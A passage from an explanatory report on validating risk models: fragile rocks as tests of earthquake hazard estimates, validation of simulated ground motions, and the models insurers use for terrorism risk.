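They then drew 20,000 hazard curves from a version of the plant's 2015 hazard model and removed every curve under which the most fragile rock had less than a 5% chance of surviving. The average estimate of the 10,000-year shaking dropped by 27%, from 1.02 g to 0.74 g. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles shrank by 49%, from 0.47–1.51 g to 0.44–0.97 g. With other plausible values for the rock's age and fragility, the drop in the average ranged from 8% to 51%.

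The original model failed an independent test, because nobody had used the rocks to build it. The revised model has not passed such a test, because removing the curves that are inconsistent with a rock is calibration. Checking the narrower range would take other evidence. The result also depends on one rock, which the researchers chose because it was the most fragile of the seven. Choosing the most fragile rock makes it more likely that measurement error exaggerated its fragility. The researchers reply that they had as much confidence in this rock as in the others, and that adding a second, sturdier rock to the test would only have weakened the limit. The assumption that all seven rocks share one age matters less, since the samples from around the chosen rock gave ages of 22,000 to 39,000 years.

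A 5% cutoff also does not distinguish between the curves that pass. Bayesian updating avoids this by multiplying each curve's weight by the rock's chance of survival under that curve, then rescaling the weights to total 100%. The table applies both methods to three invented curves with equal starting weights and a rock that has been fragile for 10,000 years.

| The rock topples once in | Chance of survival | Weight after a 5% cutoff | Weight after Bayesian updating |
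|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 years | 0.7% | 0% | 1% |
| 4,000 years | 8% | 50% | 12% |
| 20,000 years | 61% | 50% | 87% |

Rood, Stafford and Rood studied five balanced rocks at Lovejoy Buttes, 15 km from the section of the San Andreas fault closest to Los Angeles (*San Andreas fault earthquake hazard model validation using probabilistic analysis*, 2024). The oldest is about 50,000 years old, according to Imperial College London. The researchers calculated the chance that all five rocks would survive and used it to revise the hazard estimates by Bayesian updating. This lowered the average estimate of shaking with a 10,000-year return period by 65% and narrowed the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles by 72%.

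A correction this large suggests that more is wrong with the model than the weights on its branches. The researchers concluded that both the earthquake sources and the ground-motion models need re-evaluation. As with the magnitude 9 earthquake missing from the models for Tohoku, reweighting cannot correct an error that every branch shares, so the new range could be narrow and still exclude the true value.

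### Could a correct model leave these rocks standing?

Seismologists can study only the rocks that survived. Suppose 100 independent sites each had a precarious rock 10,000 years ago, and a correct hazard model gives each rock a 3% chance of surviving. On average three will survive, and the chance that at least one does is 95%. A researcher who finds a survivor and applies the 5% rule will reject the correct model. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how many rocks have fallen, but they can seldom tell when a boulder on the ground fell or whether an earthquake toppled it.

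Brune and colleagues answered in 2010 that the number and distribution of the California sites made a statistical accident unlikely. Brune (2008) had also found a pattern in the Mojave Desert. The most fragile rocks 15 km from the San Andreas fault topple at about 0.4 g, and those at 30 km topple at only about 0.25 g, as expected if earthquakes on the fault had already toppled the weaker rocks nearby. This is good evidence that shaking determines which rocks survive, but it does not show that the maps overestimate shaking, because a correct map would also imply fewer fragile rocks near the fault.

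The Yucca Mountain cavities answer the objection better, because earthquake damage to them would still be visible and geologists would have seen the failures as well as the survivors. The objection is also weaker when the discrepancy is larger. A large number of vanished rocks could explain the survival of one rock that had a 2% chance, but no plausible number could explain the survival of one that had a chance of 1 in 10²⁵.

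Neighbouring rocks also share a shaking history, so, like neighbouring sites on a hazard map, they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The analyst therefore has to work out how often at least one of the rocks would fall and use that rate in the survival formula. The shared history also weakens the selection objection for a single site, because a hundred boulders on one hill do not have a hundred independent chances of surviving. Researchers use the same methods to date rocks at different sites and estimate their fragility, so one mistake could make all the rocks seem to contradict a map.

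In *Assessment of the Site Conditions of Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Stirling, Anooshehpoor and colleagues (2002) tested whether the ground beneath balanced rocks in the Mojave Desert protects them by weakening the shaking. They found that the sites may slightly amplify rapid shaking, which would make the rocks' survival harder to explain.

Lisa Grant Ludwig and her colleagues examined 36 balanced rocks near the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults in the San Bernardino Mountains. The predicted shaking should have toppled all of them, according to EARTH Magazine's *Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults*. Popular Science's *Rocks’ Balancing Act Gives New Insight Into Earthquakes* reports that the rocks have been in place for about 10,000 years, during which 50 to 100 large earthquakes struck the area. The two faults come within about 2 km of each other there,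 and the researchers think an earthquake on one may stop at the gap or continue along the other, which would weaken the shaking near the rocks.

If they are right, the hazard map is too high for those mountains but may be too low elsewhere. An earthquake that breaks both faults could affect more people than an earthquake on either fault alone. The rocks would then be a poor reason to lower the estimates for nearby cities, although they would still show that the model treats the faults incorrectly.

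### Why the rocks can hardly ever raise an estimate

Lowering a model's rates always increases a rock's chance of surviving, so a standing rock can't be evidence that the rates are too low. Baker and colleagues call their method a "one-way comparison". Suppose shaking strong enough to topple a certain rock occurs on average once in 20,000 years, but a model implies once in 200,000. Over 10,000 years, the rock's chance of survival is 61% at the true rate and 95% under the model. The rock will probably survive, and its survival won't reveal that the model's rate is ten times too low.

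Evidence of fallen rocks could in principle reveal such an error. At the Diablo Canyon site, the six surfaces from about 21,000 years ago may date from an earthquake that shook blocks loose. The researchers found no sign of falls in the past 17,000 years and suspect that there has been no strong shaking since then. But the climate also became warmer and drier at about that time, which could have slowed erosion, and they could not tell which explanation was correct.

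This limitation matters when the owner of a plant or dam pays for the study. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns Diablo Canyon, was the main funder of the 2020 study and employed three of its eleven authors. The company can benefit from a lower hazard estimate, and the method could not have produced a higher one, although neither fact is evidence of error. A regulator would need other evidence, such as studies of the faults, to find out whether the model had left out a source of strong shaking.

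### Use in maps and engineering

In October 2010, a workshop met in Reno to develop recommendations to the US Geological Survey on using fragile features to improve the national hazard maps. Anderson, Brune and colleagues (2011), in *Workshop Report*, gave the rationale that the models behind hazard maps need testing and that only fragile features provide data for testing them at low probabilities. After a second workshop in 2019, Stirling, Oskin and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of seismic hazard models with fragile geologic features*, wrote that hazard modelers had "scarcely utilized" the features in nearly 30 years. Chen, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Mapping and Physics-Engine-Based Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks*, say that measuring the rocks and their bases efficiently, and simulating how they topple, are still major obstacles.

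In *Use of Precariously Balanced Rocks to Constrain Postglacial Earthquake Magnitudes*, Stirling and Pratt (2026) used 13 balanced boulders in New England to evaluate the US national model and to map the largest earthquakes that could have occurred since the last ice age. New Zealand's 2022 national model more than doubled the estimated 500-year shaking in the southeast of the North Island. *Evaluating the New Zealand National Seismic Hazard Model 2022* describes a search along the coast there for balanced rocks and sea stacks that could be used to test the increase.

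The rocks at Yucca Mountain never influenced the design of the waste repository, because the Obama administration cancelled the project in 2009. Engineers first formally used balanced rocks at New Zealand's Clyde Dam, as Mark Stirling, who led the work, explains in Water Power Magazine's *A world first for Clyde Dam*. The dam had been designed in the 1980s for 0.54 g. A later analysis raised the estimate of 10,000-year shaking to 0.96 g, and reviewers asked for a check against nearby balanced rocks, which had survived at least two large earthquakes on the closest fault. The final estimate was 0.55 g, close to the original design value.

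The rocks account for only part of the reduction. Stirling, McVerry and colleagues also updated the ground-motion equations and added more uncertainty to the model before using seven rocks to constrain the result (*First-Time Use of Precariously-Balanced Rocks to Constrain Seismic Hazard Estimates*, 2020). They give no separate figure for the rocks' effect.

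## Simulated earthquakes in place of missing records

A balanced rock can limit estimates of past shaking, but it provides little information about how the ground would move in a future earthquake. Engineers need that information most for sites close to a large rupture, where damage is usually worst and data are scarcest. Few instruments have recorded earthquakes above magnitude 7 from within 10 to 20 km (Goulet, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2015, *The SCEC Broadband Platform Validation Exercise*). Anyone who applies a ground-motion model there is mostly extrapolating. Since the late 1970s, seismologists have tried to fill the gap by simulating the missing records.

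### How a simulation makes a record

The program first creates a rupture by dividing a fault into small patches and setting when each patch starts to slip, how far it moves and how fast. Nobody knows these details for a future earthquake, so the program varies them at random within rules drawn from past earthquakes.

The program then needs a model of the ground, which gives the density of the rock and the speed of seismic waves at each point on a three-dimensional grid. The ground model matters because soft sediments amplify waves and deep basins trap them. The Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC), a research group that now covers the whole state, used points 80 metres apart in a study of the San Francisco Bay Area (*CyberShake Study 24.8*). Its program follows the waves from the fault to each site, usually for 50,000 steps of 0.004 seconds each.

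This calculation works best for slow vibrations. Fast vibrations depend on small features of the fault and the rock that nobody has mapped, and simulating them requires a finer grid. Halving the grid spacing takes about 16 times as much computing. Many programs therefore use physics to calculate only vibrations with periods longer than about one second, and add random high-frequency motion of realistic strength and duration. Low buildings respond mostly to the random part, while a 40-storey tower, which may take almost four seconds to sway back and forth, responds mostly to the calculated part. Engineers summarize a record by its spectral acceleration, the peak acceleration it would cause in a simple oscillator with a given period.

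### The Broadband Platform exercise

*Findings from a decade of ground motion simulation validation research* (Rezaeian, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that until about 2011, developers usually tested their own simulation programs, often by comparing the output by eye with recordings of a few earthquakes. In 2012, the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) began a stricter exercise on its Broadband Platform, software that runs several simulation methods side by side. An independent operator ran every simulation on a fixed version of the code, and all the modelers had to use the same fault geometry, magnitude and starting point for each earthquake. A panel of seven scientists who had not developed any of the methods then judged the results.

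Christine Goulet led the design of the exercise and also sat on the panel, so the designers and the panel were not fully separate. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns Diablo Canyon, helped pay for the work and employed two of the four designers.

Goulet and her co-designers also wanted to avoid a circular test. Seismologists can use recordings of a past earthquake to work out how the fault slipped, but a simulation that starts from that slip will match the recordings partly because the slip was derived from them. Each method therefore had to generate 50 random versions of the rupture from its own rules, and the panel judged all of them together.

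The first test compared simulations with recordings of 12 past earthquakes in California, Japan and eastern North America, at up to 40 stations each. For each recording, the panel took r, the natural logarithm of the recorded spectral acceleration divided by the simulated one. It then calculated a score:

Score = ½ × |mean of r| + ½ × mean of |r|

A score below 0.35, a factor of 1.4, was a pass, and one above 0.69, a factor of 2, was a failure. The panel called these thresholds subjective. Errors that cancel also raise the score less than errors in one direction. If a method predicts twice the recorded shaking at half the stations and half the recorded shaking at the rest, the mean of r is zero, the score is 0.347, and the method just passes. Some allowance for cancelling errors is reasonable, because recordings scatter widely around even a correct median.

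The table gives the results from the panel's report, *Validation of the SCEC Broadband Platform V14.3 Simulation Methods* (Dreger, Beroza and colleagues, 2015). Each comparison covers one method, one earthquake and one range of vibration periods.

| Distance from the fault | Passed | In between | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 km | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| 5 to 20 km | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| 20 to 70 km | 37% | 43% | 20% |
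| Over 70 km | 35% | 39% | 26% |

The methods did worst within 5 km, where engineers most need them. The panel attributed this partly to having few recordings for comparison.

The second test compared simulations of hypothetical earthquakes with four standard ground-motion models. The earthquakes had magnitudes of 5.5 to 6.6 and were simulated at distances of 20 and 50 km. The models should be reliable in this range because recordings are plentiful. To pass, a simulation method's median had to stay within a factor of about 1.46 of theirs at every period up to 3 seconds.

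The panel accepted four methods for estimating median shaking at periods of 0.01 to 3 seconds, for earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 to 7.2 in California and similar regions. The developer of a fifth did not submit the final code in time. Above 3 seconds, the simulations were considerably less accurate than the ground-motion models, although physics-based methods should have their greatest advantage there. One likely reason is that the exercise modeled the ground as flat layers. The panel warned that nobody could yet formally validate the methods above magnitude 8.

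Much of this was calibration, since modelers could adjust their settings for each region before the final evaluation. Two of the accepted methods changed significantly between 2013 and 2014. The 2013 versions had failed a check on how shaking fades with distance, which the 2014 versions passed at every period up to 3 seconds. However, modelers had to use one set of rules for a whole region rather than adjust them for each earthquake, which made it harder to fit the data by chance.

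### CyberShake

SCEC's CyberShake project calculates hazard from simulations instead of a ground-motion model. Its modelers simulate many versions of each earthquake and count how many produce shaking above a given level at a site. Suppose a fault breaks once in 200 years on average, and 50 of 500 simulated versions exceed 0.3 g at a site. That fault then contributes 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005 per year to the rate of shaking above 0.3 g there, which is one such event every 2,000 years on average.

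Simulating every earthquake separately would take too long, so the modelers use a property of waves called reciprocity. A push at the fault moves the ground at the site as much as the same push at the site would move the ground at the fault. They can therefore simulate waves spreading from each site once and reuse the result for every earthquake.

The Southern California study simulated an average of 626,000 ruptures per site at 335 sites, according to SCEC's *CyberShake Study 22.12*. *From Simulation to Validation* (Meng, Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 600 million records. The Bay Area study added 127 million at 315 sites, according to *CyberShake Study 24.8 PSHA Model for Northern California*. These totals are weak evidence of accuracy, because all the records in a study depend on the same ground model and the same rules for ruptures. If the ground model makes waves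 from one fault 30% too strong at a site, running ten times as many simulations will repeat the error.

To test the Bay Area study, the team simulated 64 versions of a historical earthquake and compared them with recordings from about 40 stations. Each version had the same fault area, magnitude and starting point but a different pattern of slip. The team aimed to confirm that the real shaking fell within the range of the simulations, not to reproduce the earthquake exactly (Callaghan, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Validation for CyberShake in Northern California*). For the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, the simulations had less bias than standard ground-motion models or simulations with a layered ground model (Callaghan, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *CyberShake Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Model for Northern California*). Meng and colleagues have made similar comparisons for seven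 large California earthquakes.

The team presents both the average of all 64 versions and the version that fits best. The average is better evidence. If each version had a 5% chance of matching the recordings well by luck, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 did. The team also aims for the range to capture the real shaking, which is easy if the range is too wide. A stricter test would use many earthquakes and check whether the recordings fall evenly across the range, as they should if the simulated spread is right.

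Loma Prieta was not new evidence either, because it was among the 12 earthquakes in the Broadband Platform exercise, and CyberShake generates ruptures with a later version of one of the platform's four accepted methods. According to SCEC's page on the Bay Area study, the team also dropped a correction for soil conditions after it gave a "poor fit" in the three-dimensional case. They had a technical reason, since the correction was developed for a coarser grid, but the page lists only Loma Prieta as a validation earthquake.

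### Agreement after revision

Meng (2025) reports in *Validation of Two New CyberShake Studies in California* that earlier CyberShake studies gave higher median shaking than the standard ground-motion models. The team then made several changes to make the simulated motion more realistic, such as having ruptures spread less smoothly along faults and adjusting the wave speeds near the surface. The Southern California results then agreed well with the standard models at periods of 2, 5 and 10 seconds, which Meng takes as support for the changes.

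This agreement is mostly the result of calibration, at least where the team chose a change because of its effect on the results. While preparing the Southern California study, the team found that one version of the rupture program gave a spectral acceleration of up to 5.1 g at one site in a simulated magnitude 8.45 earthquake, so they switched to a version that typically produces weaker motion at short periods. Other changes, such as using published maps of soil stiffness, had independent support. Compared with an earlier study, average shaking at the 2,475-year level fell by 12% at a period of 10 seconds but rose by 16% at 2 seconds, so the team did not simply scale the results down.

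The Bay Area study was a better test of the revisions because it used the same version of the rupture program in a different region. Median shaking there was much higher than in the standard models at 2 seconds and slightly higher at 5. Meng attributes this mainly to directivity, the build-up of waves ahead of a rupture moving towards a site. Many Bay Area faults break towards the sites in the study, and the ground model is more uniform than the southern one, so it scatters the waves less. The overall hazard was still slightly lower than under the standard models, which is possible because hazard also depends on the spread of shaking and on the mix of earthquakes and sites.

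The team plans to use a more varied ground model, which may reduce the directivity. If the results then match the standard models, the match alone will not show that the new ground model is better.

Matching ground-motion models is also a questionable goal for simulations close to large earthquakes. There would be little reason to run simulations if they had to match these models everywhere. Modelers used simulations to help extend the standard models to large earthquakes at short distances, so agreement there may partly reflect shared assumptions.

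### Past earthquakes and future ones

Before the Broadband Platform exercise, the seismologist Norman Abrahamson noticed that three modeling groups' results tended to agree when they simulated a past earthquake but varied considerably when they simulated a future one. Bayless and Somerville wrote in *Behavior of Multiple Broadband Ground Motion Simulation Techniques* (2012) that this discrepancy was hindering acceptance of the platform.

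One study gave three simulation methods the same rupture, an invented magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Southern California, and compared the shaking they produced at 60 sites. At periods above one second, the average results differed by less than a factor of 2. For peak ground acceleration, one method produced nearly five times as much shaking as another. The methods were running on default settings and two were unfinished, so the comparison probably exaggerates their disagreement. But magnitude 6.2 is well within the range of existing recordings, and the methods could disagree even more about larger earthquakes.

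Modelers who know how strongly a past earthquake shook the ground can adjust uncertain settings until their results fit, but different settings can fit equally well. Suppose the only recordings come from about 20 km away and average 0.2 g. One modeler assumes that shaking halves when the distance doubles, and another that it halves only when the distance quadruples. Both can match the recordings, but at 5 km the first assumption gives 0.8 g and the second gives 0.4 g. Modelers cannot tell from the past earthquake which is right.

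The second Broadband Platform test addressed this problem by making modelers commit to fixed rules and apply them to invented earthquakes. Two methods that pass can still differ by up to a factor of 2.1 (1.46 × 1.46). The test only works where the ground-motion models are reliable, so it cannot limit disagreement about a magnitude 7.8 earthquake 3 km from a city.

### A test for earthquakes with no historical counterpart

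Petrone, Abrahamson and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of (not-historical) large-event near-fault ground-motion simulations*, propose a test for simulations of earthquakes that have not occurred. The engineer first collects real records from several earthquakes that resemble the simulated one, then compares the strength of real and simulated shaking across a range of vibration periods. Next, the engineer compares features that affect how buildings respond, such as whether the shaking is much stronger in one direction than in others. Finally, the engineer uses a computer model of a realistic building to check whether the real and simulated shaking would cause similar damage.

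The test used 2,490 simulated records from within 10 km of a magnitude 7 rupture. Only 38 real records were available for comparison. These came from seven earthquakes, five of them below magnitude 7, and 32 of the records came from just three of the earthquakes.

The median strength of the simulated shaking mostly agreed with the real records, except for motion parallel to the fault at periods of 3 to 8 seconds, which was up to 75% too strong. The building was a 40-storey steel frame, and the measure of damage was drift, the sideways shift of one floor relative to the next as a percentage of the storey's height. The median peak drift under the simulations was 1.01% in both directions. This was slightly too mild for motion perpendicular to the fault, where the acceptable range was 1.04% to 1.40%, and slightly too severe for parallel motion, where the range was 0.77% to 1.00%.

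The simulated and real records differed more in where the damage occurred. Under perpendicular motion, the largest drift was in the top ten floors in about 85% of the simulated cases but only about 45% of the real ones. An engineer who used only the simulations might strengthen the wrong part of the tower. Petrone and colleagues conclude that the simulations are reliable mainly at periods of 0.2 to 3 seconds, a range that excludes this building's main period of 3.76 seconds.

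The choice of real records may explain some of these differences. The real records came from a database of records with strong pulses, which can occur near a fault, while the simulated set included every location within 10 km. The acceptable ranges also treat the 38 records as independent, although records from one earthquake tend to be high or low together. Ranges that accounted for this would probably be wider, which would make the narrow failures less serious but would also let worse simulations pass.

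### Checks on small earthquakes

Small earthquakes provide far more data than large ones. *Hybrid broadband ground motion simulation validation of small magnitude earthquakes in Canterbury* (Lee, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) simulates 148 earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 to 5 in New Zealand and compares the results with 1,896 recordings. A small earthquake has a simple rupture that modelers can treat as a single point, and it shakes the soil too gently to change its stiffness, so errors are easier to trace to the ground model. Because the same stations record many small earthquakes, researchers can also separate an error that recurs at one station from an error in a single earthquake. Lee and colleagues found several consistent errors and proposed corrections, including a longer duration for high-frequency shaking. *Evaluation of Uncertainties Using Simulations of Small Earthquakes* (Pinilla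 Ramos, 2025) describes a similar check of the ground model behind the Bay Area CyberShake study.

These checks are like testing a nuclear risk assessment against pump and valve records. They give good evidence about one part of the model, but little about how a long fault breaks or how soft soil behaves in violent shaking. A magnitude 7 earthquake releases about 30,000 times as much energy as a magnitude 4. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that applying the results to large earthquakes assumes the physics in the simulations scales up correctly.

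### Testing bridges and buildings

Two records with the same spectral acceleration can damage a structure differently, for example because one lasts longer. A US Geological Survey researcher and two colleagues therefore tested how bridges respond to CyberShake records (Fayaz, Rezaeian and Zareian 2021, *Evaluation of simulated ground motions using probabilistic seismic demand analysis*). For each of five sites in Southern California, they applied about 20,000 simulated records, representing 200,000 years of earthquakes, to computer models of four ordinary bridges. They compared the results with those from the conventional method, which uses real recordings.

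The two methods gave similar results at short return periods but diverged at long ones. The simulations gave a milder response than the conventional method for bridges that vibrate quickly and a more severe one for bridges that vibrate slowly, so a single correction to the strength of shaking could not remove the disagreement. Few real recordings exist at the levels of shaking where the methods diverge, so it is unclear which is more accurate. The study used a 2015 version of CyberShake, which predates the recent revisions.

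Other studies have found much better agreement for buildings. A 2024 review by Rezaeian and colleagues, covering work by a SCEC group they lead, reports that simulated and real records can cause practically the same response if researchers first select sets with similar spectral accelerations and durations. This result is useful to engineers who already know how strong the shaking should be and need realistic records of it. It does not test whether the simulations get the strength right, because the selection removes that error.

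The review concludes that a simulation can be suitable for testing buildings but not for estimating hazard, or the reverse, so calling it "validated" means little without a stated purpose. It also notes that an average error of zero can hide errors that cancel. One method produced shaking that was generally too strong but also too short. After more than ten years of work, the group has found no set of tests that would justify using a simulation method for every engineering purpose.

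US building standards allow engineers to add simulated records when they do not have enough real ones. According to the review, many engineers and regulators are still reluctant to use simulated records, partly because they saw problems in earlier versions.

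## Terrorism models used by insurers

Terrorism is harder to model than earthquakes in one respect, because terrorists choose their targets and may change their plans when someone adds guards.

### Why insurers wanted models

Before September 2001, American commercial property policies generally covered terrorism. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of that. The property and business-interruption losses were about 21 times those of the next costliest terrorist attack, a bombing in London, so an insurer that relied on past claims would have had no reason to expect losses that large.

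Mitchell and Silke (2023) point out in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* that before the September 11 attacks, insurers had not modeled how much insured value was concentrated in central Manhattan. After the attacks, insurers wanted software that would find such concentrations, estimate the loss from an attack and price the risk. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a catastrophe modeling company, released its probabilistic terrorism model in 2003.

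### How the models work

A terrorism model has five main parts:

- a database of possible targets
- a set of attack types, in broad classes such as bombings, fires, aircraft impacts and chemical or nuclear attacks
- formulas for damage and injuries
- exposure data, meaning the location and insured value of each building and the number of people covered
- an annual frequency for each combination of attack and target.

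The program runs every relevant attack at every target and works out the insured loss. It then multiplies each loss by its annual frequency and adds up the results:

Average annual loss = Σ (annual frequency × insured loss)

The same losses and frequencies give an exceedance curve. The table compares the three main models that Mitchell and Silke describe.

| | Sunstone | RMS probabilistic model | Touchstone |
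|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker | RMS | Verisk |
| Possible targets | About 1.3 million | About 7,000 | About 300,000 |
| Area with probabilities | Worldwide, with gaps | Major cities in seven countries | United States |
| Size of attacks | Small and large | Large only | Large only |
| Damage to a building | Depends only on distance | Also depends on height, age, construction and use | Also depends on construction, use and nearby buildings |
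| Source of frequencies | Past attacks, adjusted by analysts | Past attacks, known intentions and judgment | Expert panels using attack and plot data |

Mitchell and Silke took these descriptions from the vendors' technical documents, some about ten years old. Mitchell also works for Guy Carpenter, but the article criticizes the firm's Sunstone model, calling its probabilities "simplistic and somewhat arbitrary". The differences between the models should produce quite different prices for the same insurer, but Mitchell and Silke had not yet run the models on a common set of buildings or compared their output with actual losses.

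### Damage and concentrations of value

The damage formulas for conventional explosions are the easiest part of a terrorism model to validate. Engineers can compare them with blast experiments, or enter the size and location of a past bombing and compare the predicted damage with what happened to each building. As with the projections for Hurricane Andrew, these comparisons test the predicted loss from a given event but not how often such events occur.

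Sunstone would probably estimate losses to individual buildings poorly, because it assigns the same percentage loss to a steel tower and a brick house at the same distance. Its errors might partly cancel across a large portfolio. There are few or no past losses from chemical, biological and nuclear attacks to compare with the models' estimates. The three models assume quite different sizes for these attacks, and Mitchell and Silke find the choices hard to justify.

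An auditor can check the exposure data against policies and property records. An auditor can also use a map to check whether the program finds the largest concentrations of insured value, which requires no knowledge of terrorism. Insurers often measure the total value within a circle with a radius of 250 metres. RMS uses a grid of circles that do not overlap, so it can miss the worst concentration. If two buildings 200 metres apart are each insured for $300 million and the grid puts them in different circles, the program will report two concentrations of $300 million, although a single circle around both would contain $600 million. Sunstone and Touchstone move the circles to find the largest total.

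### Where the frequencies come from

Sunstone starts from a public database of past attacks. An attack in the last five years counts as 0.65, one from five to ten years ago as 0.25, one from 10 to 25 years ago as 0.08, and an older one as 0.02. The model adds these values for similar attacks, so two attacks on police stations, one from the last five years and one more than 25 years old, would score 0.67. It divides the world into eight zones, converts each score into a share of all attacks in the zone, and sets the zone's total from the number of attacks in the previous year. Analysts can then raise or lower each result by up to 20%.

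Suppose the scores in a zone add up to 67 and the zone had 300 attacks last year. Attacks of this kind on police stations would get 1% of the 300, or three a year, and the analysts could adjust that to between 2.4 and 3.6.

The weights are a judgment about how quickly old attacks stop being relevant, and they can produce odd results. If Sunstone still uses them, the September 2001 attacks lost three-quarters of their weight in September 2026 because they turned 25 years old. Sunstone also spreads a zone's attacks over the targets listed there in its database, so adding many rural targets can lower the estimated loss in cities even if the threat has not changed.

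RMS first estimates the relative likelihood of each attack scenario, assuming that a successful attack happens somewhere in the country. This depends on the type of attack, the city and the type of target. For cities, the model considers population, economic importance, symbolic sites, security and evidence of terrorists' intentions, including attempted attacks and statements by captured operatives. In a simplified example with invented figures, an attack has a 20% chance of being of a certain type, a 30% chance of striking a certain city and a 10% chance of hitting a certain class of target:

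0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006

This scenario occurs once in about 1,700 years if the country suffers one large attack every ten years on average, and once in about 8,300 years if it suffers one every 50 years. An error in the overall frequency changes every rate in the model by the same factor, so it cannot be detected from the relative likelihoods.

Touchstone relies most heavily on expert elicitation. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts typically give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The panels include people from the FBI, the CIA and the Departments of Defense and Energy. They estimate separately how likely Islamist, state-sponsored and domestic groups are to choose a given weapon, target and city, and to succeed. They also consider coordinated attacks on several targets, which matter to insurers because the losses occur at the same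 time.

Such experts may know about plots that the public does not, but another panel might give different answers, a weakness the Kouts committee also saw in the reactor studies. The attack record can do little to show which panel was right. If one panel estimates the rate of attacks on the scale of September 2001 at one every 50 years and another at one every 200, the chance of 25 years without such an attack is 61% under the first estimate and 88% under the second. The zero-event bound for 25 years excludes only rates above about one every eight years.

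Sunstone's forecasts of small attacks would be easier to test. Its owner could publish the expected number of attacks in each zone before the year begins and compare it with the actual count afterwards, as seismologists do with earthquake forecasts. A good score would still not show how to extrapolate from common small attacks to rare large ones. RMS and Touchstone leave out small attacks, so their forecasts could be checked against far fewer events.

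### Foiled plots as evidence

Successful large attacks are few, so they provide little data. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeler at RMS, has argued that plots the authorities stopped before an attack supply the missing data. They can also show what the plotters wanted to attack and how. The NRC uses precursors in a similar way.

Foiled plots are good evidence about intentions. If several groups planned to attack airports and none planned to attack farms, a model that treats them as equally likely targets is probably wrong. They are much weaker evidence about how often attacks will succeed. If plots arise at an average rate N per year and the authorities stop a fraction q of them, the rate of successful attacks is:

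λ = N × (1 − q)

Suppose a country has had ten serious plots in 20 years, and the police stopped all of them. The best estimate of N, the rate of plots, is 0.5 a year. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, which allows up to 0.13 successful attacks a year. Applying the zero-event bound to the 20 years gives 0.15 without any data on plots, so the ten plots barely improve the estimate.

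They would help much more if the analyst knew q from other evidence. Raising q from 95% to 99% would lengthen the average time between successful attacks in the country from 40 years to 200. The NRC can use thousands of tests on other generators to estimate the chance that a backup generator will fail, but police cannot run that many comparable tests of whether they would catch a terrorist group. The modeler therefore usually has to go back to expert judgment.

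The plot count also depends on policing and disclosure. Suppose two countries each had ten real plots, of which one succeeded and nine ended in arrests. One government announces all nine arrests and the other announces three. An outside analyst will see ten plots and a 90% interdiction rate in the first country, but four plots and a 75% rate in the second, although the countries are equally safe. Undercover operations can inflate the count. If police in the first country arrest 20 more people who talked about separate attacks but would never have carried them out, its count triples to 30, although the danger has not changed.

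Mitchell and Silke raise a similar objection to all three models. Attack databases mostly record attacks that succeeded to some degree, and experts without access to intelligence in every country cannot know how many plots the authorities stopped. Touchstone partly accounts for foiled attacks, and RMS considers how often each type of attack is stopped. Sunstone's attack data omit foiled attacks, so its model cannot distinguish a country with few plots from one with many plots and effective police.

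### Attackers who respond to defences

Even a complete record of plots could mislead, because attackers respond to security. Modelers use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, to reason about this. Suppose an attacker values destroying building A at 10 points and building B at 4, and would have an 80% chance of success at either:

Building A: 10 × 0.8 = 8

Building B: 4 × 0.8 = 3.2

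The attacker chooses A. The owner of A then improves its security, which lowers the chance of a successful attack there to 30%. An attack on A is now worth 3 points, so the attacker switches to B. The risk to B's insurer jumps although nothing about B has changed, while a model that relied on past attacks would still rate A as the more dangerous place.

This reasoning explains why modelers weigh security as well as symbolic value. But the result depends on the points and probabilities, which the modeler has to guess. If the attacker valued B at 3 points instead of 4, an attack there would be worth only 2.4 points, and A would remain the target. The attacker may not reason this way, or may not know about the new security. Each plot gives the modeler some evidence about these assumptions, but governments change their defences in response to the same plots, so an estimate made for one period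 may not apply to the next.

### How regulators and insurers received the models

The disagreement became public when modelers' estimates began to affect prices in particular cities. The District of Columbia's insurance regulator objected to Washington's place in the top tier of risk. The dispute would have been hard to settle with data. Washington has many symbolic targets, which should attract attackers, but also heavy security, which should stop or deter some of them. RMS's method includes both factors, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

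The modelers defend their estimates largely by describing the procedure behind them. Touchstone's documentation calls the Delphi method "well-known and accepted" for turning expert opinion into probabilities, and cites its use in forecasting warfare and technology. Regulators can inspect how the modelers chose and questioned the experts, but this does not show that the estimated frequency of attacks on Washington is right.

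Insurers have asked for few changes. Mitchell and Silke report that the models have kept the same basic design since their release. They suspect that insurers find the models good enough partly because insurers understand terrorism poorly and have seen few large losses since 2001. Some in the industry are more sceptical. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told the Treasury in 2026 that terrorism is "fundamentally an uninsurable risk" because insurers cannot predict when attacks will happen and the cost could be catastrophic.

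### A scenario loss and a price

The Federal Insurance Office describes modeling as one way to make up for the lack of terrorism claims. Its annual survey mostly avoids the problem of estimating how often attacks occur by giving insurers a hypothetical attack and asking what they would pay. The office specifies the location, the numbers of deaths and injuries, and the extent of the property damage. Each insurer calculates the loss on its policies in force and divides it among itself, its reinsurers and the government.

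The 2025 scenario, in Newark, New Jersey, produced insured losses of about $1.5 billion. The 2026 scenario combined a physical and a cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, and cost about $14.6 billion, nearly 90% of it in cyber losses. These totals exclude small insurers. They also exclude liability claims, which made up an estimated 12% of losses from the September 2001 attacks, because insurers find it hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack.

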